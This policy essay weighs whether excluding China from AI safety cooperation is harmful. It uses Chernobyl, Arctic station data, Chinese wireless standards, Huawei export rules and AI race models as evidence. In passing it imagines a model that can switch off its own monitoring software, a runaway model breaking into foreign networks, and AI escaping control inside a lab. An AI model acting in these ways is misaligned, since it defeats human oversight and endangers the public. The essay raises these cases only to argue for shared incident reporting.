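Soviet genetics suffered much worse damage than German science did, and foreigners did not cause it. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the genetics that biologists elsewhere accepted, and he won Stalin's support. By 1948 the government had made Lysenko's ideas official doctrine, and many geneticists lost their jobs. Nikolai Vavilov, the best-known Soviet geneticist, had died in prison in 1943.

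Foreign geneticists had tried to include Vavilov by choosing him as president of their 1939 congress in Edinburgh, but the Soviet government would not let him go. Soviet genetics began to recover only after Lysenko lost his political protection in the mid-1960s. Invitations do little good when a government won't let its scientists accept them. Chinese AI researchers are in a different position, since many of them publish and collaborate abroad.

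### Missing stations in the Arctic

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the other members of the Arctic Council, the main forum for Arctic states, stopped working with Russia. They later resumed some projects without it. Scientists at Russian research stations kept taking measurements, but much of their data no longer reached colleagues abroad.

López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, studied how this loss could affect climate research. They took 60 locations with stations in INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north, including 17 in Russia. Using eight climate models, they estimated conditions such as temperature and soil carbon at each location and compared them with conditions across the whole Arctic. Then they removed the Russian stations and repeated the comparison.

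They measured bias on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 50% of the Arctic is colder than −8°C, but only 30% of the stations are in places that cold. The gap at that temperature is 0.2, and the bias is the largest such gap at any temperature. For comparison, they calculated how much conditions across the Arctic would shift by the end of the century if greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high.

| Condition | Bias with all stations | Bias without Russian stations | Shift by 2096–2100 |
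|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Rain and snowfall | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Snow depth | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Soil moisture | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Mass of vegetation | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Carbon in soil | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Plant growth | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Carbon released by soil organisms | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The bias grew for all eight conditions. For precipitation and vegetation, it became about as large as the change scientists expect from almost 80 years of warming. The network lost about half its stations in the northern forests, including all those in Siberia's taiga. Losing the Siberian stations matters worldwide because thawing ground there could release a lot of carbon.

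The network was biased even before the war. Its stations tended to be in warmer and wetter places with less soil carbon, and they didn't all measure the same things in the same way. Bringing Russia back would therefore solve only part of the problem.

López-Blanco and colleagues also used modelled conditions rather than station readings, so they estimated how misleading the remaining data could be and did not count actual mistakes by scientists. Satellites can fill some of the gaps. But the comparison with future warming assumes very high emissions. With less warming, the expected shift would be smaller, and the bias would be larger by comparison.

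This split has only partly healed. In early 2024 the Arctic Council's members, including Russia, agreed to resume working-group meetings online, but these meetings do little to replace regular data from the ground.

### Would AI researchers be cut off?

The estimates by Iaria and colleagues are a poor guide to how much AI research would suffer if democracies held safety talks alone, because an AI paper posted in Beijing is now available in Boston within minutes. A German journal once took 500 days to reach Harvard. Iaria and colleagues point out that the internet has made research much easier to get, and that the hard part now is finding the best work among millions of papers.

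The finding about the top 1% is more worrying. Some of the most important work in AI is never published, because companies keep their training methods secret. But American companies keep these secrets from one another too, and inviting Chinese officials to a meeting would not change that. Exclusion matters more for what testers would share with trusted colleagues but not with the public, such as the logs from a joint test or an early warning about a new way around safeguards.

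The Arctic study suggests another risk. If Western institutes hear only about accidents in Western labs, they may get a distorted idea of what usually goes wrong. They can learn a lot about Chinese models without anyone's permission because many are free to download, whereas studying Siberian soil requires access to the site. But they can't see how a model behaved inside a Chinese company before its release, or what went wrong there. Nobody has estimated the size of this bias, and doing so would be difficult without some of the missing reports.

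## What happened when engineering and safety standards were divided?

Missing accident reports contributed to the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Soviet engineers had noticed one of its worst faults more than two years earlier, but the operators that night did not understand the danger.

Communications companies and governments have also split over standards. China tried to set its own standards for wireless internet and mobile phones, and in 2019 the United States restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei. These disputes wasted a lot of money but didn't cause any physical disasters.

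### What was wrong with the reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a type that only the Soviet Union built. Water cools an RBMK and absorbs some of the neutrons that drive the chain reaction. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils the reaction can speed up, which makes more heat and more steam. Most Western reactors need water to keep the reaction going, so losing it slows the reaction down.

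Soviet design documents stated that extra steam would slow the reaction in the RBMK too. Later calculations showed that this was true only when the fuel was fresh, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's expert advisers.

The control rods had a separate fault. Operators lower these rods into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Each RBMK rod had a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, below its absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, there was 1.25 metres of water under the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorbing part arrived, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the reactor. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

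During the test, the operators had raised almost all the control rods. They knew of a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 in the reactor, but thought it was meant to keep the power evenly spread. The computer that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. When the operators triggered the emergency shutdown, the falling rods probably made the power surge much worse, though nobody knows for certain what started it.

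Western plants usually have a strong containment building around the whole reactor. The RBMK had separate enclosures for different parts, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst fuel channels, out of more than 1,600.

### Secrecy or separation?

Soviet engineers had several warnings before the Chernobyl disaster. In 1975 an accident damaged an RBMK reactor near Leningrad in a way that some experts now see as a precursor to Chernobyl. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons programme, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

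In December 1983, tests at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction. The Chernobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, reports that engineers saw the same effect at Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. A Soviet letter about the Ignalina tests, translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, went to an organisation known only by a coded postbox number.

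The RBMK's chief designer told the other plants about the rods and promised to change them, but made no changes. The plants also didn't adopt the interim precautions he recommended. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

Events after the accident suggest that more contact with the West might have helped. In August 1986, Soviet scientists presented their account to foreign experts in Vienna. They blamed the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. But some Western analysts could not reproduce the power surge when they put the Soviet data into their own models, so they looked for a missing cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts admitted the effect in 1987. Before the accident, foreigners had only incomplete descriptions of the reactor.

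However, Soviet engineers already knew what the Western analysts worked out, but the country had no regulator with the power to make anyone act on it. Officials had approved the RBMK even though it broke many of the Soviet Union's own safety rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American companies improved their operators' training and began to study one another's accidents. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident, although they were public.

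Most of the blame for Chernobyl therefore belongs to Soviet secrecy and weak regulation. The separation between the blocs mattered too, but it was largely a result of that secrecy. Western governments had not shut the Soviet Union out of nuclear safety talks, and it had belonged to the IAEA since 1957. Chernobyl is a good example of what can happen when engineers can't see one another's failures, for whatever reason, but a poor example of the harm done by exclusion.

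The Vienna meeting also shows that a government can attend talks and still withhold information. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible in 1986 and corrected it only in 1992, after two Soviet committees had published franker reports. Western nuclear professionals had their own reasons to accept it. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International notes that they stressed how different the Soviet RBMK reactor was from their own, while repeating the Soviet emphasis on human error. An AI company could dismiss an accident at a Chinese lab in the same way.

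### What changed after Chernobyl

Flakus and Johnson recount that within five months of the accident, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents, one on warning other countries and one on helping them. Soviet engineers also modified the remaining RBMKs. They added neutron absorbers, made the emergency shutdown faster, and installed a control-room display of the number that the Chernobyl operators had been unable to see.

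Plant operators from both blocs then formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. Operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to sign its charter. They planned to share a database, exchange design and operating information, and put the staff of different plants in direct contact, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity company, told the meeting it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

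WANO's members now run more than 460 reactors and send experts to inspect one another's plants. These visits depend on discretion, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. Engineers are more willing to admit mistakes to other engineers than to the public or a foreign government. The visits are an encouraging precedent for AI companies, though nuclear operators have less to lose by sharing information because they mostly sell electricity in different places.

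Governments took longer. Representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. In *International convention on nuclear safety*, Jankowitsch and Flakus describe it as an "incentive" convention. Its members promise to follow general principles, such as licensing and inspecting their plants, and they review one another's reports on how they are following them about every three years. The convention leaves detailed technical rules to each country. If a plant falls short and its owners can't upgrade it, the government should plan to close it, but may consider the country's energy needs when deciding how soon.

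The convention has 98 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. But NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, notes that it has no provisions for verification. Reports and visits also cannot prevent every accident. When three reactors at the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, Japan was a party to the convention and the plant's owner belonged to WANO.

Still, Western governments chose to work with the countries they were most worried about. A 1995 document for the U.S. Congress called the convention an important complement to the safety aid going to countries with older Soviet-designed reactors. Keeping those countries out until their reactors were safer would have defeated the convention's purpose.

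### China's alternative to Wi-Fi

In the early 2000s, Wi-Fi's first encryption system was easy to break, and its replacement had weaknesses too. In 2001 the Chinese government set up a group of Chinese research institutes and companies to write its own wireless security standard, which became WAPI. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) tells the standard's history.

In November 2003, the Chinese government announced that from December nobody could make, import or sell wireless equipment in the country unless it complied with WAPI. The encryption method was a state secret that only 11 Chinese companies were allowed to use. A foreign company would have to make its products with one of them, and might have to reveal its own technology to a competitor.

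The government gave foreign companies until June 2004 to comply. Intel said it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI, and the industry group behind Wi-Fi threatened to stop its members' shipments to China. Only one Chinese company had gotten WAPI products certified, and they were expensive and incompatible with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

Three senior American officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to the Chinese government to complain. In April 2004, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the World Trade Organization.

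China then asked ISO and its sister body, the IEC, to make WAPI an international standard. WAPI was competing with an improved version of Wi-Fi security from the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese delegates to a meeting in Florida in November 2004. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out.

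Chinese officials had good reason to complain about the visas, but the visa problems probably didn't decide the outcome. ISO later agreed to consider the two proposals side by side. In March 2006, 8 of the 30 countries that voted on WAPI supported it, while 24 of 31 supported the IEEE's standard. Some members objected that they couldn't check WAPI for a hidden way into encrypted messages because its developers had not fully disclosed how it worked. More than 200 million devices could already use the IEEE standard, and WAPI was not compatible with it.

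The IEEE had offered in 2003 to include WAPI in its own standard, but talks in Beijing in 2005 failed, and the Chinese side found the IEEE condescending. In December 2005, before voting ended, the Chinese government told its offices to give priority to Chinese wireless technology, so WAPI still had some possible customers after it lost the vote.

WAPI is a weak example of exclusion causing rival standards, because the Chinese government began by shutting foreigners out. The objection about secrecy matters more for AI. A government that kept the details of its safety tests secret would struggle to persuade others to trust the results, but publishing a test for weapons knowledge could help people who want to build weapons.

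### China's own mobile standard

China had a better reason to want its own mobile phone standard. *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014) describes how Japan developed a standard in the 1990s that no foreign network adopted. Japanese companies that tried to make phones for GSM, the European standard, paid fees of 6–10% of the price of each phone. They also had trouble getting technical details because they had not helped write the standard. In 1990, three of the world's five biggest phone makers were Japanese. By 2004, the biggest Japanese maker had 2.3% of the market.

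The International Telecommunication Union had hoped for a single global third-generation (3G) mobile standard, but the two main camps, one led by Japanese and European companies and the other by North American ones, refused to compromise. The union instead recommended five "global standards", including TD-SCDMA, which a Chinese government institute had developed partly with technology from the German company Siemens.

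Official recognition did not make TD-SCDMA popular. The Chinese government delayed all 3G services until the technology was ready in 2009, eight years after the first rival network opened abroad. It also made China Mobile, the country's largest operator, use TD-SCDMA, although the company preferred another standard. At the end of 2012, China Mobile had 71% of China's 2G customers but only 38% of 3G customers, partly because few phones worked with its 3G network.

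China Mobile spent an estimated $32 billion on its 3G network, compatible phones and marketing. It began phasing the network out after five years, according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*. Chinese phone users waited years for faster internet because of the standard.

The split almost disappeared in the fourth generation (4G). China backed one version of the LTE standard and most other countries used another, but GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, calls them "two flavours of what is essentially the same standard". Chips had improved enough that a single phone could use both, as well as three older systems. Marukawa compares this with electrical plugs. The world has 14 types of plug and socket, but hardly anyone fights over them because adapters are cheap.

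TD-SCDMA may have been useful in the end. *TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile* (2021) treats it as a failure but describes how China Mobile later caught up in 4G. Some researchers think Chinese companies learned from the experience how to help write later global standards. China gained influence over those standards by working on them with foreign companies.

### Why the United States made an exception for Huawei

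By 2019 Huawei was one of the most active companies in the international bodies that write mobile standards. That May, the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, so companies needed a licence to send them most technology covered by American export rules. The department added another 46 affiliates in August.

The IEEE did not know whether the rules covered its work. On 29 May it confirmed that Huawei employees could not review papers for its journals, because peer review is confidential and the government restricted activities "not generally open to the public", according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. The next day, the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publications division, siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*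 reported.

The US government told the IEEE on 31 May that the export controls did not apply to peer review. The IEEE's president, José Moura, announced the end of the restrictions on 2 June in *A message from the IEEE President* (2019), and later apologised in IEEE Spectrum for any miscommunication. The restrictions lasted less than a week and went further than the government required. They show how quickly a professional body can cut people off when it is unsure of the law.

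American companies faced a similar problem in standards bodies. They were unsure whether explaining a technical proposal at a meeting would count as exporting technology to Huawei. Some companies held back to be safe, which left Huawei's proposals with less competition.

In June 2020, the Commerce Department decided that this was bad for the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let American companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence while helping to write a standard. The department wanted standards bodies to fully consider American proposals despite Huawei's "pervasive participation" (quoted in International Trade Compliance Update).

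Companies and industry groups welcomed the change, but most of those that commented said it didn't go far enough, because many other Chinese companies were on the list. In September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exception to every entity on the list and widened it to cover some software and encryption technology. The bureau now described any obstacle to American influence in standards bodies as "a national security threat", and worried that other countries would fill the gap with standards that worked against American interests.

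This is strong evidence that a country can lose by leaving a shared forum, since it comes from the US government at a time when it was trying hard to restrict Huawei. But the government wanted influence and commercial advantage, and safety was at most a minor reason. Its argument also depends on Huawei already taking part. In a new AI forum without Chinese members, American companies wouldn't need an exception to speak freely.

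The exception would also be of limited use for AI safety. It covers only voluntary standards intended for publication, so it would not protect an American company that gave a listed Chinese lab the details of a confidential weapons test. In 2022 the bureau asked whether the exception was broad enough for AI. The question became more pressing in January 2025, when the United States added Z.AI, which had signed the Seoul safety promises, to the Entity List.

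### Who paid, and how the splits ended

| Case | Who paid most | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Plant workers, firefighters and people living near Chernobyl | Decades | A disaster, then openness under Gorbachev |
| WAPI | Its Chinese developers | Five months as a general requirement | Trade pressure and the popularity of Wi-Fi |
| TD-SCDMA | China Mobile and Chinese phone users | About five years of service, after a long delay | A shared 4G standard and better chips |
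| Limits on work with Huawei | American companies and Huawei's engineers | Days for peer review, about a year for standards work | Complaints from industry and American self-interest |

In the communications cases, the split soon hurt the people who caused it. China Mobile lost customers, and American companies lost influence and complained to their government. The officials who neglected the RBMK's faults suffered little for it before 1986. Unit 4 produced electricity for more than two years, and customers could not tell from the electricity they received that the control rods were dangerous.

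### Why phones are a poor guide to AI safety

A phone is more useful when it works with other people's phones, so buyers push companies towards a common standard. A reactor works just as well if foreign reactors follow different safety rules, and the same is true of most AI models. If two countries use different tests for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, customers may never notice. Some might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer requests.

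Competition could therefore push companies towards a common standard that is too weak. Much of the harm from a dangerous model might also fall on people who never bought it, as Chernobyl's fallout did on farmers in other countries. Compulsory testing, which Hassabis proposes for the United States, could provide some of the missing pressure to make models safe, but someone would still have to make sure the test was good.

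Phones that could use two networks were a cheap technical fix that ended the mobile split, but a similar fix would work for only some AI standards. A company can put its model through both a Chinese and an American test, but no technical fix will protect people from a model built in a country with a looser limit on dangerous development.

Nuclear safety is a closer match, and it suggests that countries can accomplish a lot without identical rules. After Chernobyl, countries kept their own reactor designs and regulators but began reporting accidents to one another and letting foreign experts visit their plants. AI developers could do the same before their governments agree on a single danger threshold.

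Governments might not have an AI disaster as obvious as Chernobyl to persuade them to cooperate on safety. The Soviet government at first said nothing in public about the explosion, and other countries found out two days later because a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the radiation. If an AI model escaped its developers' control inside a closed lab, other countries might have nothing to detect.

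## How could rival standards feed an arms race?

Two governments with incompatible safety standards may both be careful but unable to show each other that they are. Each might then speed up its own AI development, or cut back on testing, in case the other is doing the same.

### Two tests that nobody can compare

Suppose country A tests how much a model helps beginners plan a biological attack, and scores it from 0 to 100 with 60 as the danger line. Country B counts how many dangerous questions a model answers and grades it from 1 to 5, with the danger line at 4. American and Chinese documents have differed in much the same way over chemical weapons.

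B announces that its new model got a grade of 3. A's officials can't convert this to their own scale because the two tests measure different things, so they guess that it means a score anywhere from 40 to 80. They would rather overprepare than be surprised by a weapon, so they plan for 80. B's officials make the same sort of guess about A's latest model, which scored 55. Both governments tell their labs to hurry, although neither model has crossed its own country's line.

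Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

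A common measure would not have prevented this. Both sides agreed on what a missile was, but the United States couldn't count the Soviet ones and Khrushchev exaggerated their number. The build-up continued even after the United States learned the truth, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. A shared AI test would be no more useful against a government that lied about its results.

### Restraint that nobody can check

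Without an agreed test, inspectors can't check whether a lab has stopped at a danger line. How much this matters depends on what each government would do if it knew the other was holding back.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that people who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead think a race to build AI far beyond human ability is a trust dilemma. Such a race could lead to war or to AI that nobody controls, so each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too.

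Some invented scores show the difference:

| Outcome | Value to us in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to us in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only we race | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Knowing that the rival has stopped doesn't change this, so inspections would need to be backed by penalties. In the trust dilemma, holding back is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A shared test that raised a government's confidence that its rival would hold back from 40% to 60% could be enough to end the race.

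*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, both sides fear coming second so much that they race no matter how large the disaster they risk. Better measurements of the danger would therefore not slow them down.

### Fear of looser rules

A government may also worry that its rival's companies are getting ahead because they do less testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy reduces its own safety more when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. This result follows from their assumption that autocracies care less about disasters. They support that assumption with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which may have little bearing on AI labs. But a government that merely believed its rival cared less about disasters would probably reduce its own safety too.

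Incompatible standards make it hard to tell whose rules are looser. China's compulsory registration looks stricter than America's voluntary checks, but American labs publish far more about dangerous capabilities. People in either country can therefore choose the comparison that makes the other look careless.

### Warnings that stop at the border

Suppose a lab in B finds that its model can switch off the software monitoring it. B's reporting system has a category for this, but A's doesn't, and the two governments have no arrangement for sharing reports. A lab in A later has the same problem.

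Rival standards would make the race less safe without necessarily making it faster. They could also speed it up if an accident looked like an attack. If a runaway model from country B broke into country A's computer networks, A's government would have to decide quickly whether B had ordered the break-in. A shared format for incident reports would make B's explanation easier to check, though A might still not believe it.

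### A race with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

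The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, so a safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 point if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give the rival nearly a 20% chance of success, compared with none if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, but it can stop at 0.3, because the rival would then have to drop below zero to win outright.

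The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The rival could still overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth half a point, which is worth 0.3 points on average.

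The model gives critics of exclusion some support. If shutting China out increases enmity, disaster becomes more likely even if nobody's technology changes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

The model also suggests that leaving China out of the race would reduce the risk of disaster only modestly while American companies compete with one another. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 67% with five teams and 61% with four. This assumes that companies are as hostile to each other as countries are, which they probably aren't.

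### Can knowing too much be dangerous?

The model's most awkward result is that teams take more risks when they know more. With two teams and the same range of capability, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full enmity | Half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% | 23% |

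A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team rarely wins unless its rival is weak too. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader takes big risks whenever the other is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning.

Taken literally, this supports rival standards, because two incompatible tests could hide who is ahead. If talks let American and Chinese testers compare results, both sides might learn that their models were almost equal and cut corners on safety out of fear.

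Talking is probably less dangerous than this suggests, because the safest case in the table no longer applies. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that AI teams were nearly in that position, because nobody knew which methods would work. Today companies advertise their test scores whenever they release a model, so the United States and China already know roughly how close they are.

Dialogue could also reduce enmity. In the example, the extra risk from knowing both teams' capabilities disappears if enmity falls from 1 to about 0.76. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. Their calculations also leave out any agreement between the teams, which can only react to each other. Two governments that discovered they were close in capability could agree to slow down together.

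### When information helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. The team with the higher score usually wins, but how often depends on what the researchers call decisiveness. The leading team's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *d* is the difference in scores and *m* is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.3, that chance is 57% if *m* is 1, 86% if *m* is 6 and more than 99% if *m* is 20.

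If a small lead makes little difference to who wins, a team gains little by cutting corners, and it is safer for all teams to know each other's capability. A weak team that would have taken risks without knowing its rivals' capability learns that it is far behind and stops trying so hard. When small leads are decisive, public information is more dangerous than private information because close rivals cut safety drastically. In the main example, the change occurs when *m* is about 6.

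They illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Rival close behind | Rival far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons programme | High risk: long-range missiles in the 1950s |
| **Capabilities known** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The four cases were chosen to fit the model, so they can't prove it, and some have other explanations. For example, many countries stayed out of the nuclear race because an ally protected them. But the table still illustrates how secrecy can intensify a race as well as ease it.

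It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as progress becomes faster and more predictable, and AI progress has probably become both since they wrote. But the leading labs keep overtaking one another, so a small lead doesn't seem to give any lab a lasting advantage.

In their model, races are more dangerous when the loser can also cause a disaster. A team then gets less benefit from its own caution, because the other team's carelessness may harm it anyway. This seems closer to AI than a race in which only the winner's safety matters, since Chinese and American companies will both keep releasing models.

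### Should the one behind catch up?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is always the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a more complicated answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed* because their model lets countries wait until they understand a technology better.

If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country isn't very capable, it waits, and the danger grows when it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging country is fairly capable, it would rather use risky technology now than lose. The danger then falls when it catches up, because it can compete without taking that risk.

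On this view, a hostile rival is most dangerous when it is just behind, which is roughly where American companies say China is. The model doesn't show whether the US government should extend its lead or let China close the gap, since either might be safer than the present position. But it implies that small restrictions could backfire if they annoyed China without slowing it much.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that making a dangerous technology a little safer can tempt countries to use it when they would otherwise have held off. A shared test could have this effect if governments treated a pass as permission to deploy a model that was still quite dangerous.

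*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose too much by breaking it. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader in AI that wanted such a bargain would have to offer its rival something valuable, and an invitation to a meeting would not be enough.

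### What else drives the race?

The race with China was a political issue in the United States well before AI safety standards split, so the split can't have started the race, though it may be helping to keep it going. American officials and technology companies began to worry in 2017, when the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two years before the AI safety institutes held their first meeting without China.

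Chip controls alone could sustain an arms race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead China to look for ways to put pressure on the United States, and each side's response provokes the other. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls also strengthen China's drive for its own AI by making it more aware of its dependence on others. Neither effect has much to do with how models are tested, so if the US government joined a common safety standard but kept the chip controls, most of China's reasons to hurry would remain.

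Commercial competition gives companies another reason to move fast. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer, and investors expect a return. A common standard might stop companies from competing by skipping tests, but only if governments enforced it at home.

Military plans are a third cause of an arms race, and safety standards barely address them. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". The safety institutes don't set rules for weapons, and WAICO's founding agreement covers only civilian AI.

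A project can also continue after the fear that started it has passed. If the people running it no longer care what a rival is doing, good information about that rival won't restrain them. Albert Einstein urged the American government to look into atomic weapons, but later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

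Some evidence suggests that exclusion makes things worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that leaving Chinese institutions out of the institute network had weakened the prospects for cooperation. They didn't claim that it had made anyone build AI faster, and there is still no clear case of a government or company speeding up because safety standards were split. The evidence fits a weaker version of the worry, that exclusion removes one of the few restraints on a race that has other causes.

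### Is it really an arms race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were among the first to warn that talking about a race could itself be dangerous. They thought both the talk and a real race could increase the risk of conflict and encourage people to cut corners on safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further and called the idea of a US–China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to Transformer. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China isn't racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the government was mainly trying to spread AI through the economy. They write that the race to AGI is between American companies that use China as an excuse.

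The evidence for this is fairly good. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one big project, which would be hard to hide. But the evidence is less clear than the word "fiction" suggests. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and in its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths" for it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was "running several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient.

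Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object to the word "race" because AI has no finish line. They also think leads don't last. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. On this view, faster American progress also speeds up China's.

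This is a good argument about models, but it is weaker for hardware. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They also admit that self-improving AI might produce a lasting lead, though they doubt it.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks there are two real AI races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers. Almost nothing except money and physical limits restrains either race. His view is more compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's than it seems, because two countries can compete hard over chips, weapons and exports without both trying to build AGI first.

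Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can run as fast as they like without being in an arms race, if winning would be bad for the winner. This is close to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. It would be easier to persuade a government to stop if it came to believe that winning would harm it than if it had to sacrifice its own interests.

Calling AI development an arms race might also help start one. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create a security dilemma where there was none, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

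In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan that began by stating that the United States was in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American researcher at a conference in Shanghai at the time, heard a Chinese participant complain that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures, according to Transformer. This is only one remark, and it was about an American plan rather than a meeting without China, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

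### Do people use China as a reason to weaken safety rules?

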